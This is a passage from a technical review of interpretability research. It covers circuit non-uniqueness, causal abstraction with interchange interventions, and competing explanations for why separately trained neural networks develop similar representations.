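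The two skull networks were also produced differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate a cause. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, accept the contrast but find that wiring and depth account for part of it. When they kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the other weights, many units became symmetrical. They also took a densely connected network and repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more regular units. Standard pruning methods didn't produce this regularity at the same size. Gradient descent still never reached the organisation of the evolved networks.

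*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks trained by gradient descent, one with an extra penalty that favoured regular activations. The two drew nearly identical butterflies, but the penalised network's units followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. Evolution can't explain the difference, since neither network was evolved, although the paper shares two authors with the skull paper.

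It is less certain that large models have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but made mistakes with chickens, ducks and geese. Because this is a difference in behaviour, it can't show that identical behaviour hides different mechanisms. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that its correct answers don't show whether it now has one procedure for adding or still has several.

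### How many explanations one small network allows

Asking whether two networks have the same mechanism assumes that each has a single mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, which they searched for explanations in two ways.

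The circuit-first search runs every subnetwork on its own and keeps those that still compute XOR perfectly. It then labels each unit with a logic gate if some threshold on the unit's activation reproduces that gate's output. The search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 536 labellings each, or 45,543 labelled circuits in total.

The algorithm-first search starts with a logical formula for XOR and looks for units that could hold its intermediate values. It tests them with interchange interventions, which record the units' activations on one input and paste them into a run on another. The network's output should then match the formula's output after the same swap. Méloux and colleagues tried two formulas and found that 159 ways of locating them in the network passed this test for every swap, including at least one for each formula.

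As the networks' hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. No network had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

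These totals overstate how much the explanations differ. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 labellings. In several of them, the first layer computes NAND (true unless both inputs are true) and NOR (true only if both are false). One labelling calls a second-layer unit "NAND or NOR", and another calls it "NAND". The two labels disagree only when NOR is true and NAND is false, which no input can produce. We could force this combination by pasting in the NAND unit's activation from the input (1, 1) and the NOR unit's from (0, 0), and the result would show which label is right.

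The 24 labellings also split into two sets of twelve, which differ in which of the two first-layer units is labelled NAND and which NOR. Both sets are possible because each unit's activation falls into one of three ranges, depending on whether zero, one or two inputs are true, and the threshold separating true from false can go in either gap between the ranges. Describing each unit as counting the true inputs would cover both labels.

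Better tests and descriptions would therefore rule out many of the alternatives, but perhaps not all, because both formulas in the main example had already passed the interchange interventions.

### Maps that align any network with any algorithm

Interchange interventions belong to a general framework called causal abstraction. Roughly, a network implements an algorithm if we can map the network's internal states to the algorithm's so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects.

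Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study this criterion on a task with four inputs. The network must decide whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". A natural algorithm computes the two truth values and compares them. On the input (a, a, b, c), they are true and false, so the output is false. If we replace the first truth value with the one from an input whose first two items differ, both are false and the output becomes true. The network meets the criterion if swapping the corresponding part of its hidden layer always has the predicted effect. The share of swaps that have the predicted effect is its interchange intervention accuracy.

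The difficulty is deciding what counts as the corresponding part. It could be a set of neurons, or a set of directions in the layer, which one finds by rotating the activations. The definition also allows any other invertible map of the layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that if arbitrary maps are allowed, a network implements every algorithm for its task, provided that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
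- every layer gives different inputs different activation vectors;
- some activation vector at every layer leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third conditions. Since each input has its own vector, a complicated enough map can extract from it any intermediate value the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the map can produce a vector that makes the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts. A sorting network that met these conditions would therefore implement both insertion sort and merge sort, even if it had only memorised a table.

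The theorem assumes that the network can do the task, but in experiments on the equality task, flexible maps reached over 80 per cent interchange accuracy even in networks with random weights. Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia models on indirect object identification, where the algorithm checks which of two orders the names appear in. Flexible maps aligned this algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. But accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in the data used to fit the map. The map had apparently memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a step that the model uses for names in general.

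### Different circuits from one model

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ask the opposite question, whether circuits that look different are really different mechanisms. They use a copying task like the one induction heads perform, but with longer sequences and unrelated tokens in between.

Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were, using four frequency bands and a mixed control set. They searched for circuits in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, by testing connections one at a time and removing those that barely affected the model's output. They ran three searches per token set in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

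The circuits contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. Three results nevertheless suggest that the models handle rare and common tokens by the same mechanisms. Connections found in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance. Interchange interventions showed that activations from one band could replace those from another. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits, so some of the variation comes from the search.

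A positive control makes the negative result more convincing. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, disabling components confirmed that copying and answering from memory relied on different groups of them, and the same analysis detected the difference. The analysis could still miss very small differences in the Pythia models, or differences at the level of token positions or of features inside a component.

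The interchange interventions are more informative about mechanism than the performance tests. Insertion sort and merge sort both work on lists of common numbers and lists of rare ones, so success across conditions can't by itself show that two circuits use the same algorithm. Together, the comparisons show that a difference between two discovered circuits is weak evidence of a difference in mechanism. Since each comparison is between circuits from the same model, whether separately trained models share a mechanism remains open.

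The results fit well with those on the XOR networks, where a single network also contained many valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues count these circuits as incompatible explanations, while Bayat Makou and colleagues treat interchangeable circuits as samples from one class. The second reading seems better when circuits differ only in which redundant connections the search kept, but less convincing when two explanations predict different results for the same intervention.

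### Stricter criteria, coarser descriptions and restricted maps

Méloux and colleagues found that, in their networks, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a different explanation. They think it is more promising to require that an explanation cover the whole network and give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. Evaluations can also be stricter about which connections count as part of a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

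A coarser description, such as one that keeps only the connections that recur in most searches, leaves out differences that don't matter for the question at hand. But a description that is too coarse fits every network that solves the task, as "sorts the list" fits both sorting procedures and the lookup table.

Restricting the maps prevents the trivial alignments in Sutter and colleagues' theorem. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the interchange accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas that of the most flexible maps was nearly perfect from the start. This supports using linear maps, but their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's own, which suggests that they may also learn part of the task. A linear restriction assumes the network stores its intermediate values linearly. If it stores them in curved coordinates, like those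 of the map (a, b + a²) discussed earlier, a linear test could reject the right algorithm. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

These replies suggest a workable standard for comparing two networks. Researchers should fix the level of description and the class of maps before looking at the results, then check that the same algorithm passes the same intervention tests in both networks, on inputs not used to fit the maps. An untrained network should fail these tests. The conclusion would still be relative to the chosen level of description.

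A unique explanation may also be unnecessary. Méloux and colleagues note that an explanation can be useful for prediction and control even if others do equally well, and that physicists work with two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. This view is reasonable for someone who wants to correct a known error, but it is less satisfactory for predicting what a network will do in new circumstances, where the predictions of previously equivalent explanations may differ.

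### Unusual inputs, interventions and further training

The easiest test is to try unusual inputs, which can separate networks that agree only on a test set, just as a list of nine numbers exposes the lookup table. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) gives a neural example. A network built by hand to compute |x| is right for every x, while most ReLU networks trained on points from an interval give wrong outputs outside it. But if two networks compute the same function everywhere, no input can separate them.

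Interventions can distinguish mechanisms that produce identical behaviour, because they change the computation partway through. But they may also put a network into states that never arise in normal use. For example, we might force NOR to be true and NAND to be false, which no input can do. The result shows how parts of the network would respond in that state, which may have no bearing on the network's ordinary behaviour. Using activations recorded from real inputs reduces this problem, but the combination of activations can still be one that never arises in normal use.

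Further training can also reveal differences, because each update depends on the weights and hidden activations as well as the output. Lehman and Stanley, who also co-wrote the skull paper, trained the evolved and conventional skull networks on the part of the picture around the mouth. In the target image, the mouth gradually opened and closed 30 times. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, but the conventional networks progressively corrupted it, even after a search for the settings that best limited the corruption.

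The target images came from changing one weight in the evolved network, which might have given it an unfair advantage. But the evolved network also forgot less on two sequences based on pictures from an image-editing model, one with an open mouth and one with a smaller nose, though results varied across such targets. When the target was an X painted across one side of the skull, both kinds of network forgot a great deal. The evolved network's advantage therefore depends on the new task fitting the structure it already has.

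Networks that run the same algorithm can respond differently to training. Lehman and Stanley added spare units to the evolved networks with outgoing weights close to zero, which left the pictures unchanged. The more units they added, the more the networks forgot. Two settings related by a parameter symmetry can also learn at different speeds. In the earlier model y = a · b · x, a small gradient step changes the product ab in proportion to a² + b². This is 13 for the setting (2, 3) and 37 for the equivalent setting (1, 6), so the second initially learns almost three times as fast. When two networks with the same outputs respond differently to training, researchers have to intervene on their intermediate values to find out whether the algorithms differ or only the weights.

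## What could explain convergence that the output theorem does not cover

Separately trained networks often have similar hidden layers. To explain this by their outputs alone, we would need three premises:

1. Well-trained models reach the same output probabilities.
2. Equal output probabilities fix the output embeddings up to a linear map.
3. Fixed output embeddings fix the hidden layers.

The second premise is the output theorem, which holds for any pair of models that meets its conditions. The first premise holds only approximately, which is a problem for applying the theorem because Nielsen and colleagues showed that models separated by a small KL divergence can have very different embeddings. The third premise is false without an added assumption. A network can transform a hidden layer and undo the change later, and Theiss and colleagues showed that redundant units can reshape a layer's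 geometry. The added assumption could be that later layers barely distort distances, as in Nelson and colleagues' bound, or that the network needs all its units, as in *Contravariance Theory*. Neither paper shows that large trained networks satisfy its assumption.

The measurements don't fit this explanation well either. Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement between convolutional networks is weaker near the output than in earlier layers, but it should be strongest near the output if it spread backwards from there. The representations in image and text models also agree to some extent, even though the models don't share a list of outputs. Other explanations are based on the data, the training process or the architecture.

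### Shared structure in the data

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, suggest three reasons why networks converge. First, as the number of tasks a network must perform grows, fewer representations work for all of them, which is a version of the contravariance principle. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks are biased toward simple solutions, and this bias may be stronger in larger networks. The third reason matters because a larger network also has more ways to compute the same function, so capacity alone could make networks less alike.

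*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) treats the variety of tasks as the most important factor, and the tasks must together cover the space of the underlying data. It also argues that limits on energy or computing power may make networks more alike by removing unnecessary activity, whereas Huh and colleagues suggest that such limits could make specialised systems less alike.

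Huh and colleagues also propose what networks converge towards. In their simplified world, events happen one after another, and each model observes them in its own form, such as pictures or words. A contrastive learner is trained to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from random pairs. With enough data and a suitable network, the inner product of its vectors for observations a and b becomes

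f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. If rain makes up 10 per cent of all observations but 30 per cent of those near an umbrella, the ratio is 3 and its logarithm is about 1.1. If every event has exactly one picture and one word, the ratio is the same for pictures as for words. An image model and a text model should therefore have the same inner products, apart from the constant.

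This conclusion is stronger than the output theorem's because it fixes the geometry up to a rigid map. The same network supplies both vectors in the inner product, so stretching one can't be offset by shrinking the other. But the argument applies only to the vectors that enter the loss, so, like the output theorem, it leaves the earlier layers unconstrained.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark were more alike. They also showed that arranging colours by how often they occur together in images, or by how often their names occur together in text, gives roughly the same arrangement as human perception. The main objection is that real observations are not one-to-one. Captions are incomplete, and a picture can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their image–text agreement reached only 0.16 out of 1,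 and they leave open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledge that researchers' shared preferences and hardware may make models alike.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, try to separate what models share from what they don't. They write the vector for an input X as

f(X) = A (Z(X) ⊙ M(X)) + noise

where Z(X) lists the attributes that X has, M(X) gives their strengths, ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry, and A holds a direction for each attribute. Only Z is the same for every model. Two inputs with many attributes in common will be neighbours in any good model, but their exact distance depends on A and M. This could explain why Gröger and colleagues found more convergence in neighbours than in overall geometry.

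The account predicts less noise for familiar inputs. Bangachev and colleagues found that language models and text-embedding models represented common words more similarly than rare ones. The noise was roughly proportional to one over the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common would have about half the noise. Common words differ from rare ones in other ways, so a better test would vary how often the same words appear in the training data.

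### Belief states

A model that reads a sequence may need information that has no effect on its next prediction. Suppose a source repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and we start reading at an unknown point. After either "01" or "10", the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the token after that must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A good predictor has to distinguish the two cases eventually, although its output embedding need not do so yet.

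This source is a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An ideal predictor keeps a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far, and updates it by Bayes' rule. A recurrent network processes each token once, so its hidden state must store whatever information from past tokens is needed to predict later ones. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can attend to earlier tokens.

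Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether transformers represent belief states anyway. They trained one on Mess3, a process with three hidden states. The possible beliefs about those states form a fractal inside a triangle. A linear map from the final residual stream reproduced the fractal, even when they fitted the map on 20 per cent of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the structure disappeared.

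In Mess3, different beliefs lead to different next-token probabilities, so the output could account for some of this match. A second process, with 36 belief states, is a better test because many of these states give the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented the beliefs well for this process, but all the layers together did. Distances between the represented beliefs followed the true belief distances (R² = 0.95) more closely than they followed differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

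Optimal prediction doesn't require this linear arrangement. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the second process perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. The data alone can explain why the information is useful, but not why trained networks store it linearly, which presumably also depends on something in training.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) extended the test to other architectures in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*. Transformers and three kinds of recurrent network all learned the predicted belief geometry on three processes. Two of these processes would need infinitely many states in an ordinary hidden Markov model, but a few continuous coordinates can describe the beliefs. After the fitted map was applied, the angles between beliefs in transformers and LSTMs (a type of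 recurrent network) matched the theory with R² between 0.99 and 1.00. These comparisons combined all layers and used only the part of the activations that the map selected, so they don't show that the networks agree layer by layer or in the rest of their activations.

Linear readouts also can't show that a network uses its beliefs. Testing that requires an intervention, such as the patching experiment in *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies transformers trained on interacting agents. Extending the theory to natural language is harder. The processes Shai and colleagues studied had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas beliefs about real text would need more dimensions than a residual stream has. Models would have to compress them, and two models might do so differently.

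### Noise in stochastic gradient descent

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights using a few examples at a time. To a first approximation, this adds a second term to what training minimises:

average loss + η · average squared gradient for a single example

where η is the learning rate. In the earlier model y = a · b · x, the squared gradient is proportional to a² + b², the same quantity that sets how fast each setting learns. Among settings with ab = 6, it is smallest when a and b are equal. SGD therefore has a preference between settings that compute the same function.

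Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, apply this idea to deep linear networks placed between fixed invertible maps. Two such networks may differ in width, depth, fixed maps and starting weights, and each may receive its own invertible linear transformation of the inputs. Ziyin and Chuang prove that if each network's solution has the smallest squared gradient among its lowest-loss solutions, every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of the other, up to rotation and overall scale. Most lowest-loss solutions don't match in this way, because of the parameter symmetries of linear layers.

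A small case shows how this preference differs from weight decay. Two networks with one hidden layer must both output (x₁, x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are independent with equal variance and the label noise is the same for both outputs. Network B receives the first input multiplied by 10. Up to rotation, the preferred hidden layers are:

| Network | Input | SGD noise | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, x₂) | (x₁, x₂) |
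| B | (10x₁, x₂) | (2.7x₁, 2.7x₂) | (3.2x₁, x₂) |

With SGD noise, B's hidden layer is an enlarged copy of A's, so their linear CKA is 1. With weight decay, B's layer keeps some of its input's stretching, and the CKA is 0.77. The SGD solution removes the stretching because the gradient for B's outgoing weights depends on the size of the hidden activations, while the gradient for its incoming weights depends on the input only through its total size.

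*Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the theorem first appeared, reports an experiment that is consistent with it. Two six-layer linear networks, trained independently on differently transformed images of digits, became aligned at every pair of layers.

The result fails under weight decay, training in infinitely small steps, transforming the labels, or giving each network features that the other doesn't see. The proof also needs the remaining errors to be independent of the input. But the main reason to doubt that the theorem describes real networks is that it predicts too much agreement. It predicts that every layer matches every other, whereas Wolfram and Schein found that language models agree most at similar relative depths. Ziyin and Chuang themselves note that the middle layers of their networks do little meaningful computation. The theorem is best seen as proof that training can produce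 agreement that the function doesn't require.

### Small and large initial weights

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, offer a theory that covers nonlinear networks but is less exact. They treat the layers before a hidden layer as one smooth map and the layers after it as another, and assume that the architecture affects only how fast each map learns. For two inputs whose hidden vectors start close together, the squared distance between those vectors ends at

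d² = H/2 + √(H²/4 + S²)

Here S is proportional to the distance between the inputs times the distance between their target outputs, and H depends mainly on the initial weights. If S = 1, the squared distance between the hidden representations is 1.05 when H = 0.1 and 10.1 when H = 10. The data therefore determine this distance when the initial weights are small, so networks trained from different seeds should end up with similar distances. If the initial weights are large, the distance still depends on their random starting values.

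Van Rossem and Saxe's theory, with two learning rates fitted for each network, closely matched the training of a 20-layer network on two data points, and of variants with other connections and nonlinearities. The match was only qualitative for two digits in a full dataset of handwritten digits. The theory breaks down if the initial weights are so large that the hidden vectors start far apart.

Van Rossem and Saxe's formula for small weights disagrees with Ziyin and Chuang's theorem about network B. Changing x₁ by one unit moves B's input by 10, changing x₂ by one unit moves it by 1, and either change moves the target by 1. The formula therefore predicts squared hidden distances in the ratio 10 to 1, as weight decay does, whereas SGD noise would make them equal. The theories describe different conditions, since van Rossem and Saxe leave out the noise that drives Ziyin and Chuang's result.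 In practice, the ratio may depend on how noisy training is and how long it lasts.

### What the architecture contributes

Networks share some structure before training. In a wide layer with random weights, the inner product of two inputs' activations is a sum over many random units, so after scaling for width it is nearly the same for every seed. The variation between seeds falls with the square root of the width, so quadrupling the width halves it. This could partly explain why Kapoor and colleagues found some agreement between untrained networks. *Contravariance Theory* notes that untrained networks often predict brain responses well above chance, though usually less well than trained ones.

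However, architecture can't explain the belief geometry. Riechers and colleagues found that randomly initialised networks fitted it poorly, and that very different architectures learned it from the same data.

The architecture can still shape the intermediate layers, as Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) showed in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They trained one-layer transformers on Mess3 processes. The final residual stream matched the belief geometry, but the stream between the attention layer and the MLP formed a different fractal. Bayes' rule updates a belief one token at a time, with each update depending on the last, whereas an attention layer adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens in parallel.

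Piotrowski and colleagues worked out what a belief would look like if each token made a separate correction. In one of their processes, a token's influence should be multiplied by 0.55 with each further position, falling to about 0.17 after three. The trained attention weights followed this pattern closely. The MLP then turned the result into the correct belief. A recurrent network has no attention step, so we have no reason to expect the same intermediate fractal in it, even if it ends with the same beliefs.

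### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when we change one part of training:

| Change | Shared data structure | SGD noise | Smooth-map theory | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | Agreement if models are good | Agreement | Agreement only if initial weights are small | Agreement before training |
| More width | More agreement | No effect once wide enough | Same geometry, perhaps a different scale | More agreement |
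| Weight decay | More agreement, through simplicity | Can reduce agreement | No prediction | No effect |
| Different data | Less agreement if the structure differs | No effect from linear changes to inputs | Less agreement if distances change | No effect |
| Different objective | Less agreement if tasks are narrow | Less agreement if labels change | Less agreement if target distances change | No effect |

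Networks that learn modular addition from the same data but start from different seeds often use different frequencies. Shared data therefore don't always lead to one solution, which rules out the simplest versions of these explanations. Varying the width is less informative, because two of the explanations predict that wider networks will be more alike.

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets to test whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The training objective had a large effect on this consistency, while architecture and model size seemed to matter little. Self-supervised models were more consistent than image classifiers or models trained on images with text. This is evidence against a purely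 architectural explanation, but the study measured how consistent the similarities between models were across datasets, not how similar the models were. It also used existing models, whose objective, data and size often varied together.

In controlled experiments, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied how many training examples the two shared (*Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*). CKA between the two networks generally rose with the overlap, in both image classifiers and small language models.

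One experiment separated tasks from data by using images that each had a shape, a digit and a colour. Both networks were trained on the same images, but their labels could differ. Task overlap ranged from one network classifying shapes and the other digits to both identifying all three attributes. CKA rose with task overlap even though the images never changed, so shared images alone can't explain the rise. But the tasks also became harder, going from 8 and 10 classes to 800 for each network, and the contravariance principle would predict more agreement for that reason alone. A fairer test would compare two networks that learn the same 80 classes with two that learn different sets of 80.

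Li and colleagues also calculated how much information overlap gives about CKA. The score was 0.36 for shared data, 0.57 for shared tasks and 0.75 when both varied together. The first two scores come from different datasets and different models, so they don't show that tasks matter more than data.

Weight decay could provide a sharper test, because Huh and colleagues expect regularisation to favour agreement, while Ziyin and Chuang proved that weight decay can prevent agreement. The two networks would need differently transformed inputs, as in the example with network B. With identical inputs, weight decay can also lead to a single geometry, as Braun and colleagues showed for linear networks, so the two explanations would predict the same result.
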